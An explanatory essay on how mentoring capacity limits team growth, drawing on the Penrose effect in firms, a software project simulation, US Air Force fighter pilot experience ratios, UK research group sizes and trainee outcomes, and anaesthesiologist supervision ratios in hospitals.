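The economist Edith Penrose argued in 1959 that the need to teach new managers could limit how fast a firm grows. A growing firm needs more managers, who must learn how that particular firm works, and only its existing managers can teach them. According to *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (2005), growth makes the firm more complicated to run at the same time as new managers take up the experienced managers' attention. The firm cannot quickly get more experienced managers, so if it keeps growing fast, its existing operations suffer. A firm that expects this slows its growth until the new managers have learned the job.

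Economists call this the Penrose effect. It predicts that fast growth in one period will be followed by slower growth in the next, which researchers can check without data on how people spend their time.

Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, tested this prediction using records of 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019. They repeated a 2011 study by Lockett, Wiklund, Davidsson and Girma, which found the predicted slowdown among 11,525 Swedish firms between 1987 and 1996. Both studies looked at organic growth, which excludes employees gained by buying other companies. Both also compared each firm with itself in other years, so that permanent differences between firms would not affect the result.

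In the Netherlands, the coefficient on the previous year's organic growth was −0.440, with a standard error of 0.005. This means that, allowing for size and age, a firm that grew ten percentage points faster than usual one year grew roughly 4.4 points slower the next. The coefficient stayed between −0.380 and −0.469 across many changes to the method. The relationship was stronger in firms with fewer than about eleven employees (−0.498) than in larger ones (−0.299).

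The slowdown does appear in the data, but managers' time is only one possible cause. A firm might win one big contract, hire for it and have no reason to hire again the following year. Such uneven hiring could also explain the stronger result in small firms, where a single new employee can mean 20% growth. Lockett and colleagues thought that a growing firm uses up its easiest opportunities and that the strain on managers adds to the slowdown. The statistical method may also add to it. An unusually fast year raises a firm's own average, and with only about four observations per firm, the other years will look slow by comparison.

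Acquisitions also test Penrose's argument, because the buyer gets people who already know how to work together, including experienced managers. If a shortage of such managers slows growth, buying a company might help. In Sweden, ten extra percentage points of growth by acquisition went with 0.84 points more organic growth the next year. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found a fall of 0.09 points instead. However, acquisitions made two to four years earlier did raise Dutch firms' organic growth, and moderately related businesses helped most. It seems that experienced managers from outside can help a firm grow, but only after they have spent some years learning how their new owner works.

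*Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* looked at Japanese firms that had expanded into the United States. Rapid growth slowed later growth in industries that relied heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that is hard to write down. This fits Penrose's argument better than a story about one big contract does, because only an experienced colleague can pass on such knowledge. The same pattern appeared in highly unionised and highly globalised industries, though, so tacit knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

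In the other study, Ringov, Asija, Joseph and Szulanski examined ten years of records from thousands of outlets of a large American restaurant franchise to see what happened to existing work during an expansion. Esade's *Can companies grow too fast?* reports that existing outlets followed the company's routines less closely when their managers were also opening new ones. Managers with more experience of expansion coped better but still faced this trade-off. At the online retailer, however, one ordinary hire had not reduced the feedback that existing team members gave each other. Opening a restaurant demands much more of a manager than welcoming one engineer, which may be why existing work suffered only at the franchise.

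### From skilled trades to researchers

The Swiss and German surveys cover people with vocational qualifications, such as trained technicians and office staff. These hires have already passed national examinations in their occupation, so their new colleagues mostly need to teach them how the employer does things. A researcher who moves into alignment from another field may also have to learn the subject, in which case the surveys' figure of three to ten weeks would be too low.

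Limited evidence suggests that more skilled work costs more to teach. Blatter and colleagues found that hiring costs generally rose with the skill a job required. Muehlemann and Pfeifer found that in Germany, a 10% higher wage went with adaptation costs about 20% higher. Half of that increase is automatic, because a month of lost output costs more when the worker earns more. The other half suggests that better-paid newcomers lose more weeks of output or need more training, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the higher wage explains the whole increase.

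Disruption cost adds up the hours of everyone who helps. The German figure of roughly nine weeks might mean that ten colleagues each lost a few days, which most teams would hardly notice. But if the newcomer's questions are about which experiment to run, perhaps only one person can answer them, and that person could lose much of the nine weeks. The surveys calculate wages separately for managers, skilled workers and unskilled workers, but the published averages do not show how much each group helped.

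Researchers may also take longer to become able to train others. In Penrose's account, growth can resume once the new managers know the firm, because they can then train others. Learning the firm might take a year in a business with clear routines. On the four software projects, developers were still moving towards more important tasks after three years. If research taste develops at a similar pace, people hired at the start of a two-year surge could do plenty of useful work during it, but few would become senior experts before it ended.

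Research, however, can be easier to divide than running a company. Penrose's managers have to coordinate because they run one business, whereas two research groups can work on separate questions and meet once a month. An organisation might also recruit an established group together with its leader, who could supervise from the first week. The Dutch acquisitions are a reason not to expect too much from this, although a small research group with its own project probably has less to integrate than a company that has just changed owners.

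## How fast can a team grow before mentoring uses up its experts' time?

Twenty senior experts who spend 30% of their time mentoring can train 40 newcomers at once if each newcomer takes 15% of one expert's time. If each newcomer takes half of an expert's time, as in Brooks's example, they can train only 12. A team that hires more newcomers than its experts have time to train may not get trained people any sooner, because each newcomer gets less help and takes longer to learn. RAND, a research institute that advises the US Air Force, worked out how this happens in fighter squadrons, where new pilots fly only under an experienced pilot's supervision.

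### The limit on newcomers

Suppose a team has *S* senior experts and can spare a share *r* of their time for mentoring. With a mentor load of *m*, the largest number of newcomers the team can train at once is

*N* = *rS* / *m*

If 20 seniors each spend 30% of their time mentoring, and each new hire takes 15% of one senior's time, the team can train 0.30 × 20 / 0.15 = 40 new hires at once. If training takes six months, that allows 40 hires every half-year, or between six and seven a month.

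Halving the mentor load raises the limit as much as doubling the number of seniors, and is probably much cheaper. The team can choose the share *r*, but 30% is already a lot to ask. The online retailer's seniors may have spent about an eighth of their working week sitting with their teams, on top of their other mentoring.

### Twenty seniors take on twenty newcomers

Suppose 20 newcomers join 20 seniors on the same day. Each newcomer needs 15% of a senior's time for six months, while their output rises steadily from zero to 60% of a senior's. These numbers are only an illustration.

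Mentoring the 20 newcomers takes 20 × 0.15 = 3 seniors' time. After *t* months, each newcomer produces 0.1*t* of a senior's output, which reaches 0.15 after a month and a half. Until then the team produces less than it did before anyone joined, and it loses a little over two senior-months of work in total. After that it starts to catch up. A newcomer's total output after *t* months is 0.05*t*² senior-months and the total mentoring is 0.15*t*, so the two are equal after three months. By the end of the six months, the newcomers have produced 36 senior-months of work and received 18 of mentoring.

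The results for other mentor loads, with everything else unchanged, are:

| Mentor load | Newcomer's output covers the current cost after | Total cost repaid after | Senior time taken by 20 newcomers | Senior time taken by 40 newcomers | Most newcomers at once if *r* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month | 2 months | 10% | 20% | 60 |
| 15% | 1.5 months | 3 months | 15% | 30% | 40 |
| 20% | 2 months | 4 months | 20% | 40% | 30 |
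| 25% | 2.5 months | 5 months | 25% | 50% | 24 |
| 50% | 5 months | 8 months | 50% | 100% | 12 |

Swiss employers' answers imply a load of roughly 25% if one colleague gives all the help. Newcomers' output makes up for the senior time spent on them by the same dates whether 20 or 40 join, because doubling the intake doubles both the output and the time spent. The larger intake takes more of the seniors' time until then.

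The example makes fast hiring look easier than it is, partly because mentoring probably takes more time at first. If each newcomer takes up 30% of a senior's time at the start and this falls steadily to zero over the six months, the total help needed is the same, but the team takes four months instead of three to make up the time it spent on mentoring. The 20 newcomers would also take up six seniors' time on their first day. If they arrived evenly over six months, they would never take up more than three seniors' time.

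Newcomers may also produce nothing useful until someone has trained them. In that case, according to Shape of Code's software engineering blog post *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law*, a newcomer must stay after training for longer than the training effort divided by the newcomer's output. Here that is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 months, so the team breaks even seven and a half months after the newcomers join. The blogger looked for data on training effort in software projects and found none.

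A reader's comment under the post recommends sending all the newcomers' questions to one existing member, so that nobody else has to stop work. In the example, three seniors would have to teach full time while the other 17 worked without interruption. This might save time, since an interruption takes away more working time than the minutes it lasts. But the teachers would need to know the whole project well, and those are usually the people a team can least spare.

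### Work that only seniors can do

So far we have assumed that a month of work from a newcomer is as useful as the same amount of work from a senior, but newcomers cannot solve the hardest problems. If the 20 seniors would otherwise spend all their time on such problems, that work shrinks by 15% for the whole six months, however much the newcomers produce. With 40 newcomers it shrinks by 30%. If a new group arrives every six months, the loss continues until some of the newcomers have become senior experts.

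Most seniors also do some routine work, though, and handing it over can change the result substantially. If routine work takes up 30% of their time, 14 seniors' worth of time is left for hard problems. After three months, the 20 newcomers can do all the routine work. Mentoring still takes three seniors' worth of time, but that leaves 17 for hard problems, 21% more than before anyone joined. A team whose seniors have already delegated everything they can doesn't get this benefit.

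The team can also share the mentoring between seniors and other colleagues. If only a third of the 15% has to come from seniors, the limit rises from 40 newcomers to 120. However, the other colleagues would then have to do the work of 12 full-time people, and a team of only seniors and newcomers has no such colleagues.

### When newcomers become mentors

Over several years, the most important number is how long it takes a newcomer to become a mentor. Suppose every mentor trains one newcomer each half-year, at a load of 15%, and nobody leaves. A team that starts with 20 seniors then grows like this:

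| When a newcomer can start mentoring | Team size after two years | Team size after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Six months after joining | 320 | 5,120 |
| Two years after joining | 100 | 380 |
| Never | 100 | 180 |

In the fastest case, the team doubles every six months. If newcomers take two years to become mentors, the team eventually doubles about every 13 months, and if they take three years, about every 17. Spending more time on mentoring makes up for only part of this delay. With two newcomers per mentor instead of one, the team of 380 would have 1,140 people, still less than a quarter of the 5,120 in the fastest case.

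The fastest case also assumes that someone with six months' training teaches as well as an original senior. After eighteen months, only one mentor in eight would be an original senior. The assumption is hard to believe for something like research taste. Penrose's growing firm has to pause for much the same reason.

### Training in a simulated software project

Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick built a computer simulation of a software project that includes the time experienced staff spend training new staff. Abdel-Hamid wrote the original version for a doctoral thesis in 1984, and the two published a book about it in 1991. The simulation uses system dynamics, a method for tracking how quantities such as staff numbers and undetected errors affect one another over time. It counts new and experienced staff separately because, as Abdel-Hamid (1990) explains in *On the Utility of Historical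 Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, experienced staff get less of their own work done while they train new staff.

Han (1997), in *Using System Dynamics in Business Simulation Training Games*, reproduced the equations for newer software. In these equations, training each new hire takes 20% of one person's time. Han labels this value "trainees per new hire", but the equation uses it as trainers' time. Newcomers take 80 working days on average to become experienced, and until then they produce half as much as an experienced colleague. Training one newcomer therefore takes about 16 days of a trainer's time, or just over three working weeks. This is very close to the three weeks of colleagues' time that Swiss employers reported in 2016, and about a third of what German employers reported.

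The agreement with the Swiss figure may be a coincidence. Han does not say where the individual values came from. *The Use of Statistical Measures to Validate System Dynamics Models* (Stephan, 1992) reports that the model's builders interviewed software managers at three organisations, filled gaps from published research, and then held a second round of interviews, also at three organisations. The 20% is therefore probably a manager's estimate or a figure from earlier literature, not a measurement of veterans' time.

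Abdel-Hamid describes the simulation's hiring limit as the largest workforce that managers think their experienced people can handle. In Han's version, the limit is three new hires for each experienced person. At 20% each, three new hires take up 60% of an experienced person's time, twice the share in the worked example. A team that hired up to this limit would quadruple in size, and could quadruple again about four months later, once all the new hires had become experienced. The builders meant the simulation for single projects of 10,000 to 250,000 lines of code, where nobody would try to grow this way, so the limit is a poor guide to how fast an organisation can keep growing.

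Other equations show drawbacks of such growth. With three newcomers per veteran, the team makes about 75% more errors per task than a team of veterans would, and someone has to find and fix them. Communication takes 6% of everyone's time in a team of ten, 24% in a team of twenty and 54% in a team of thirty. If a team of 20 veterans hires one more person, its output at first falls by about 2%, even before counting extra errors, because everyone spends more time on communication. Training alone would not reduce output, since the newcomer does half a veteran's work from the first day and takes only 20% of a veteran's time to train.

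The equations also understate the work lost when veterans teach. They subtract training hours from the whole team's working time and multiply the remainder by the team's average productivity. With three newcomers per veteran, that average is 62.5% of a veteran's productivity, so each hour a veteran spends teaching reduces the team's calculated output by only 62.5% of what the veteran would have produced in that hour. The equations also don't account for work that only veterans can do. Both choices make rapid hiring look better than it would be for a team that depends on a few experts.

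### How well the simulation matched real projects

Abdel-Hamid and Madnick tested the simulation on two projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which had not taken part in the interviews. The projects produced software for two satellites, DE-A and DE-B. The managers of DE-A had expected it to take 1,100 person-days, but it took about 2,200. Stephan, whose thesis Abdel-Hamid supervised, measured how far the simulation was from the records at various points during each project:

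| Typical error | DE-A | DE-B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated completion date | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Person-days used | 9.3% | 2.8% |
| Size of workforce | 17.6% | 11.0% |

Stephan treated errors below 10% as acceptable. The simulated workforce size missed that standard on both projects, although the typical error on DE-A was only about one person. Stephan argued that the simulation still followed the general rise in staff, and that it was meant to help people understand projects rather than predict exact numbers. The close match on completion dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the managers of DE-B did not change their estimate until day 260.

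In another test, graduate students acted as managers and chose staffing levels every 20 days. The simulated staffing levels differed from theirs by 11% to 21.5%. This is a reasonable check on the simulation's hiring rules, but none of these tests compared simulated training hours with real ones. A simulation could match a project's total cost while allotting too little time to training and too much to something else.

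Abdel-Hamid (1989), in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, used the simulation to test how staff turnover, hiring speed and the time new people take to become experienced affect a project's cost and duration. Together they could raise both by as much as 40 to 60%. Mentoring is probably only part of that. In Han's version, people stay for 673 days on average, so training replacements takes about 16 / 673, or 2.4%, of the experienced staff's time. Even if people left three times as often, it would take only about 7%. More of the cost probably comes from empty posts and newcomers' slower work.

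### Fighter squadrons with too many new pilots

The Air Force keeps much better records of training than software firms do, because it counts the hours each pilot flies. New fighter pilots fly as wingmen under an experienced flight lead, and normally count as experienced after 500 hours in the type of aircraft they fly. This usually takes about two years and eight months.

By the late 1990s the Air Force was running short of experienced pilots. It had trained few new ones during the cuts at the start of the decade, and then the airlines began to hire heavily. From 1997, three pilots left active duty for every two the Air Force trained. It could replace them only with newly trained pilots, so its squadrons became less experienced even when they had enough pilots.

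In *The Air Force Pilot Shortage*, Taylor, Moore and Roll (2000) calculated how much a squadron of 18 F-16s must fly to keep all its pilots in practice. A flight lead needs 12.5 flights a month to maintain their own skills. If 65% of the squadron's pilots are experienced, flight leads have to fly 13 times a month to supervise everyone. If only 40% are experienced, they have to fly 18 times, which is 44% more than they need for themselves. New pilots need about 13 flights a month in either case.

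These figures show a weakness in the formula *N* = *rS* / *m*, which gives every newcomer the same mentor load. When 65% of pilots are experienced, there is about one new pilot for every two experienced ones, and supervision adds almost no flying because the flight leads would be flying anyway. Between 65% and 40%, each extra new pilot per flight lead adds about five flights a month, or about 40% of the flying a flight lead needs. An office may work similarly. One newcomer can sit in on work that the expert has to do anyway, but three newcomers may need more of that work than the expert has.

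The squadrons could not fly more because they were short of engines and spare parts, and their maintenance crews were also losing experience. They could not even fly all the hours already in the budget, so new pilots had to share a fixed amount of flying.

"Everything is done in pairs in the fighter community," an Air Force planner told Air & Space Forces Magazine, and simple arithmetic follows from this. If every new pilot flies with one experienced pilot, new pilots get half of the squadron's hours between them, however many of them there are. Suppose a squadron flies an average of *H* hours per pilot each month and a share *e* of its pilots, less than half, are experienced. Each new pilot then gets *H* / 2(1 − *e*) hours, while each experienced pilot has to fly *H* / 2*e*. Taylor and colleagues work through the cases of 33% and 25%, with an average of 17 hours, and the same rule gives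 the other rows here:

| Experienced pilots | New pilots per experienced pilot | Monthly hours for a new pilot | Monthly hours for an experienced pilot | Months to become experienced | Pilots who become experienced each year, per 100 in the squadron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 17 | 17 | 32 | 19 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 14.2 | 21.3 | 38 | 19 |
| 33% | 2 | 12.8 | 25.5 | 43 | 19 |
| 25% | 3 | 11.3 | 34 | 48 | 19 |

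Once half the pilots are new, bringing in more does not raise the number who become experienced each year, which stays at 19, and everyone waits longer. The result could be worse, because pilots who fly too rarely lose skills and have to use some of their flights to regain them. When only 25% of the pilots are experienced, the same share as in a software team at Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's hiring limit, a flight lead would need to fly more than 24 times in about 20 flying days.

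The same thing would happen to the 20 seniors in the worked example if each newcomer needed a fixed total of 0.9 months of a senior's time. With 30% of the seniors' time available, between six and seven newcomers could finish each month. If the team took on 80 newcomers at once instead of 40, the group would take a year to finish instead of six months. People in offices can learn a good deal from documents and from each other, so they might not slow down quite this much.

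### Where the Air Force set its floor

The Air Force had been aiming for at least 45% experienced pilots in each fighter squadron, with a minimum of 40%. Results from Taylor and colleagues' full model, which covers training in more detail than the pairing rule, suggest that this target was too low. In the model, new pilots start to fly less than flight leads once the experienced share drops below about 60%. At 50%, they fly about one and a half hours a month less than the squadron's planned average of 17.1 hours, and at 35% they fly more than three hours less.

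A small shortfall can grow. When new pilots take longer to learn, the squadron becomes less experienced, and the next group gets fewer flying hours too. The Air Force planned to send 370 new pilots a year to its fighter units, the number it needed to fill its fighter jobs in the long run. If new pilots had learned at the normal speed, the share of experienced pilots would have settled between 40% and 45%. When Taylor and colleagues allowed for slower learning, that share eventually fell below 25%.

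After seeing this analysis, Air Force leaders agreed in April 1999 to aim for at least 55 to 60% experienced pilots. At 60%, that means no more than about two new pilots for every three experienced ones. They also cut the number of new fighter pilots to 330 a year and decided to send 30 of them to the Air National Guard and the Reserve, where more than 95% of fighter pilots were experienced. Taylor and colleagues had calculated that sending 40 a year would keep new pilots in the regular squadrons from falling behind. But the Air Force had tried something similar in the early 1980s, and people still resented it because of reports that the young pilots' safety and discipline had suffered.

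The new target did not end the problem. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Gains on the Pilot Retention Front*, RAND estimated in 2002 that the fighter units could absorb about 302 new pilots a year, while the Air Force planned to send them 330 and needed 382. Penney (2025), in *Want Combat Airpower*, puts the overall shortage at about 2,000 pilots for more than twenty years, over half of them fighter pilots. Experts' time is not the only reason for the shortage. More working aircraft would also have helped, because a squadron with 40% experienced pilots would need almost 20% more flights than one with 65%.

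*Hurry Up and Wait* (Lara, 2024) simulated two ways to train pilots faster in today's squadrons: dropping the requirement for a minimum number of flights, and redesigning how pilots learn to fly fighters. Both helped somewhat, but the Air Force still needs more experienced pilots now to have more later. Until recently it could not hire experienced pilots from the airlines, whereas software firms and research labs can recruit experts from outside.

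## How many trainees can one supervisor carry before results suffer?

Fighter squadrons need so many experienced pilots because a new pilot has to fly with one. A PhD student can work alone for most of the week, so academic supervisors take on many more trainees each. The average life-science group in the UK has one leader and about six other people. The best UK data show no size at which adding people stops raising a group's output. Trainees from large groups leave academia more often, though group size may not be the cause. The clearest sign of harm comes from American hospitals, where patients do slightly worse when one anaesthesiologist covers more than two operations at once.

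### Papers per person and papers per leader

For *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) emailed 2,849 group leaders in UK biology departments and asked how many people were in their groups. They analysed the 398 who replied and had been at the same university for the previous five years. Their groups averaged 7.3 people: the leader, three PhD students, two postdocs (researchers who have a PhD but don't yet lead a group) and about one technician or assistant. The largest group had 31 people.

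The average group published 22 papers in five years. The number of papers rose in proportion to group size raised to the power of 0.57, so a group twice as large publishes about 1.5 times as many papers, or about a quarter fewer per person.

This looks like evidence that large groups work badly, but a second calculation suggests otherwise. Cook and colleagues fitted a straight line to the same data:

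papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader)

For the average group, with 6.3 other members, this gives 22 papers, as it should. For other sizes it gives:

| Members besides the leader | Papers in five years | Papers per person, counting the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 21.5 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 32.9 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 55.7 | 2.2 |

On this line, the twenty-fourth member adds as many papers as the fourth. Papers per person fall only because the 10.1 papers that don't depend on the number of other members are divided among more people. Cook and colleagues also tried two curves in which each extra member adds less than the one before, but neither fitted significantly better than the line. They concluded that leaders contribute much more than anyone else, and that in a large group the leader's contribution is spread over more people.

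The line gives only a group's total, though, so it can't show who did the work. The figure of 10.1 papers is its prediction for a leader with no group, and very few leaders in the sample worked alone. Cook and colleagues also point out that a leader's own contribution might shrink as the group grows.

A bigger problem is that leaders reported their group size on the day they answered the email, while the papers came from the previous five years. Some leaders may have published a lot first and then won the money to hire more people. Group size also explains less than a fifth of the variation in output, which ran from no papers to 177.

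Quality did not seem to fall with group size. A group twice as large published in journals with a roughly 7% higher impact factor (a measure of how often a journal is cited), and its papers received about 9% more citations a year. The group's makeup mattered more than its size. Each postdoc was associated with about 3.5 extra papers over five years, and each PhD student with about 1.5. Groups with more PhD students published in slightly less-cited journals, and those with more postdocs in slightly more-cited ones.

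Cook and colleagues recommend paying for more leaders with small groups, unless a postdoc or student costs less than a fifth as much as a leader. They add that appointing more leaders would probably lower the average quality of leaders. Their advice is sensible when money is short and good candidates are waiting for jobs. But when leaders are scarce, papers per leader matter more than papers per person, and papers per leader rise with group size throughout the table. A leader with 12 people publishes 33 papers, compared with 21 or 22 for a leader with six. A field with plenty of money and few senior people could reasonably accept larger groups, even if they publish fewer papers per person.

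Counting papers leaves out what happens to the trainees, who may learn less from a leader they rarely see.

### Who stays in science

In the preprint *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) looked at what became of trainees in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. They matched records of who trained whom from the Academic Family Tree, a website that volunteers fill in, with a database of publications. The combined data covered 309,654 scientists and more than nine million papers.

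Xing and colleagues defined a trainee's group as everyone the same mentor trained within five years before or after that trainee graduated. A group is therefore much larger than the number of trainees a mentor has at one time. If training takes five years, a mentor who trains ten people in ten years has about five at once. For each graduation year, they then compared trainees from the largest quarter of groups with trainees from the smallest quarter.

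A trainee "survived" if they had at least one trainee of their own within 25 years of graduating. In the 1990s, the survival rate was 30% to 40% lower for trainees from large groups than for those from small groups. The gap had appeared in all three fields by the 1950s. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* gives the preprint's 1990 survival rates for physics as 61% for small groups and 33% for large ones.

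Among trainees who stayed, those from large groups received more citations and trained more people themselves. In chemistry and physics in the early 1990s, trainees from small groups were more likely to train a few people, while those from large groups were more likely to train more than five. But when Xing and colleagues included the people who left, trainees from small groups had more citations and more trainees on average, except in chemistry, where those from large groups still trained more people.

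The journal published the study in 2025 with the two halves of its title reversed, so that it now says trainees "thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups". Survival is especially hard when the mentor is very productive, according to both the preprint and NERDS (2025), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen that took part in the study. The published version draws on about 1.5 million scientists. Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* reports that it found survival 38% to 48% lower for trainees from large groups between the 1980s and 1995.

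Even with a gap this wide, mentors with large groups may each have produced more future mentors than those with small groups. At the 1990 rates for physics, a mentor with a large group needs 61 / 33, or about 1.85, times as many trainees for the same number to stay in academia. Groups in the largest quarter may well have been more than 1.85 times the size of those in the smallest. A field that is very short of mentors might therefore prefer large groups, even though a university concerned about its trainees' careers might prefer small ones.

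### The mentor's attention, or the choice of trainees

Sinatra, one of the study's researchers, suggests as an explanation in the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) that trainees in large groups may have to compete fiercely for their mentor's time and attention. Neither version of the study measured attention directly, though the preprint used the number of papers a trainee wrote with the mentor during training as a stand-in.

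In large groups, the trainees who survived had written more papers with their mentor than those who left, but in small groups there was no noticeable difference. One would expect this if mentors of small groups help everyone about equally, while mentors of large groups have to choose whom to help. However, mentors may also choose to write papers with people who would have succeeded anyway.

Trainees in large and small groups may also have differed before they joined. Xing and colleagues therefore compared trainees who were similar in other ways, such as their own early publications and their mentor's publications and career stage. Those from large groups were still more likely to leave academia. But the researchers did not match trainees by university or career plans. A famous chemist with a large group may attract students who plan to work in industry, and a student who goes on to run a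 company's laboratory may count as a dropout.

Matching on early publications could also hide part of the effect. A trainee who gets little help will probably publish less in the first few years, so comparing only trainees with similar early records leaves some of the harm from poor supervision out of the estimate.

Missing records may exaggerate the gap. A scientist who later has students seems more likely to appear on the Academic Family Tree, because those students can add their teacher. If a mentor trained eight people and the website lists only the two who became professors, that mentor will seem to have had a small group in which everyone stayed in academia. Xing and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using the three fields the website covers best. They also shuffled trainees among mentors at random, and the gap disappeared, so it did not come just from how they divided the groups.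 But the shuffling would also have removed any bias in who got listed, so this test can't rule that bias out.

It is even harder to credit large groups for the better results of their survivors. Suppose 100 people join large groups and another 100, equally talented as a whole, join small ones. If the weakest leave first, the 33 survivors from the large groups will be more impressive on average than the 61 from the small groups, even if both kinds of group taught them the same things.

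Large groups probably do end some trainees' careers, because crowding would explain both the lower survival and why some trainees write more papers with the mentor than others. How much of the 30% to 48% comes from crowding is unknown.

### Postdocs do much of the teaching

The size of the average UK group implies that the leader can't do all the supervision. At the 15% mentor load in the earlier example, the group's 6.3 people would take up 95% of the leader's time. If the leader spends 30% of a forty-hour week on supervision, each person gets just under two hours, or about 5% of the leader's week.

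Postdocs and more senior students provide some of the training that a supervisor does not. In interviews for *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom and the United States*, 26 of 32 students said they had learned their experimental techniques mainly from these colleagues.

In *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019) tested whether this teaching works. They recruited 336 students who started biology PhDs at 53 American universities in 2014. Each year for four years, the students submitted a piece of research writing that nobody else had edited. Two raters who did not know whose work they were reading scored it on twelve skills, such as forming a testable hypothesis, choosing controls and recognising a study's limitations. The students also reported which members of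 their lab took part in ten kinds of activity, such as lab discussions and data analysis.

About 35% of the students improved steadily over the four years. The odds of steady improvement were 4.2 times as high for students who reported that postdocs joined in lab discussions. If 20% of students improved steadily in labs where postdocs did not join in, an odds ratio of 4.2 would mean that about 51% improved steadily in labs where postdocs did. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 11.1, so the second figure could be anywhere from about 28% to 74%. Senior students' participation in discussions also predicted progress between the third and fourth years. Simply having a postdoc in the lab made no detectable difference.

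In the survey, nothing that lab heads did predicted their students' progress, and neither did the quality of students' contact with academic staff. Lab heads may still matter. Nearly every head probably takes part in lab discussions, which would leave almost no labs without that help for comparison. The head also chooses the postdocs and decides whether the lab holds discussions, so a lab where postdocs speak up may have a better head.

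The study has other limitations. Feldon and colleagues tested 78 possible predictors, so a few would probably have looked important by chance, although they adjusted their results for this. By the fourth year, 57% of the writing scores were missing. The study also measured only skills that show up in writing, which leaves out laboratory technique and much of what people mean by research taste.

Other studies support the idea of spreading supervision among several people. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields, and found that PhD students with several supervisors later trained more students themselves than those with one. In *Mentoring practices that predict doctoral student outcomes in a biological sciences cohort*, students with unhelpful advisers fell less far behind, or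 not at all, if other researchers around them supported them. NERDS describes itself as a fairly big group "with several mentors who are by themselves not too busy".

Supervising in tiers can make a large group manageable. If each trainee takes 15% of a supervisor's time, a leader can supervise two postdocs, who each supervise two students, without anyone spending more than 30% of their time on supervision. That group has seven people, close to the UK average. If each student also supervises two newcomers, the group grows to 15 without adding to the leader's work.

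However, each tier needs people who know enough to teach. A postdoc has spent years on a PhD, but a team that hires only newcomers has nobody for the middle tier. The leader may also have to look at everyone's work when it's hard to judge whether a project is worth doing. In Feldon and colleagues' study, postdocs helped students improve their research skills, but this doesn't show that postdocs could have replaced the leader in choosing the research.

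### Institutions that limit group size

Some institutions deliberately keep their groups small. The usual example among research institutes is the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, whose scientists have won many Nobel prizes. But the laboratory also chooses its group leaders very carefully and gives them steady funding, so we can't tell from its record how much the small groups contributed.

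The US National Institutes of Health took a milder approach and began to review applications from well-funded labs more closely. Cook and colleagues report that this followed an analysis by Jeremy Berg, a former director there, in which the number of papers a lab published and the quality of the journals seemed to peak at about $750,000 of funding a year and then decline. But Berg offered no statistical test of the peak, and Cook and colleagues suspect that the decline was not real. They found no such peak in the UK, although they looked at the number of people in a lab rather than its funding.

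A limit on group size works best where there are good people waiting to become leaders. British universities have plenty, since only about 3.5% of people with a science PhD get a permanent academic job, according to figures that Cook and colleagues cite. If nobody suitable is waiting, the limit only reduces the number of trainees.

### Patients and the number of operations

Hospitals can measure the harm from too little supervision better than labs can, because they record what happens to each patient. In the United States, an anaesthesiologist often supervises several operating rooms at once, with a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee doctor (a resident) staying with each patient. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) compared 578,815 adults who had major surgery at 23 hospitals between 2010 and 2017. For each operation, the researchers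 calculated the average number of operations the anaesthesiologist was covering at once during that operation. They then matched patients who were similar in health, type of surgery and hospital.

They counted patients who died within 30 days or had a major complication, such as heart trouble or an infection:

| Operations covered at once | Patients who died or had a major complication | Extra cases per 10,000 patients |
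|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% | – |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% | 19 |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% | 69 |

The second step up added 50 cases per 10,000 patients, compared with 19 for the first. The difference between the top and bottom rows is unlikely to be due to chance (odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.21). The effect of the first step is less certain, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.08.

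The researchers did not assign anaesthesiologists at random. A hospital may give its anaesthesiologists extra rooms on days when it is also short of nurses, and the nursing shortage could then cause some of the harm. If schedulers give extra rooms mainly to anaesthesiologists with easy cases, the study could instead understate the harm. Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledges in University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that others need to replicate the result.

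Even if the whole difference is real, how many operations an anaesthesiologist should cover also depends on whether the hospital can hire more of them. An anaesthesiologist who goes from about 1.5 operations to 3.5 can look after more than twice as many patients, but each patient's risk rises by about a seventh. A hospital that can hire more anaesthesiologists should probably do so. If it can't, having each one cover fewer operations will make some patients wait for surgery, which has its own risks.

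The study also provides little evidence about teaching, because accreditation rules for training programmes let an anaesthesiologist supervise residents in no more than two rooms. The higher ratios therefore apply to nurse anaesthetists, who are already qualified. Novices would presumably need more help and make more mistakes that somebody has to catch.

### When two people need help at once

A supervisor can have plenty of spare time on average and still not be free when needed. Epstein and Dexter (2012) examined this in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, using minute-by-minute records of 15,656 operations over a year in 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. They identified when an anaesthesiologist had to be present, such as when a patient was going under or waking up, and counted how often too few would have been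 available.

The hospital would have run short of anaesthesiologists at least once on 35% of days if each covered two rooms, and on 99% of days if each covered three. These estimates assume that any free anaesthesiologist could step in for any other, so the real problem might be worse. But running short doesn't always put a patient in danger. Abouleish and Stead replied that in practice a case sometimes waits until the anaesthesiologist is free.

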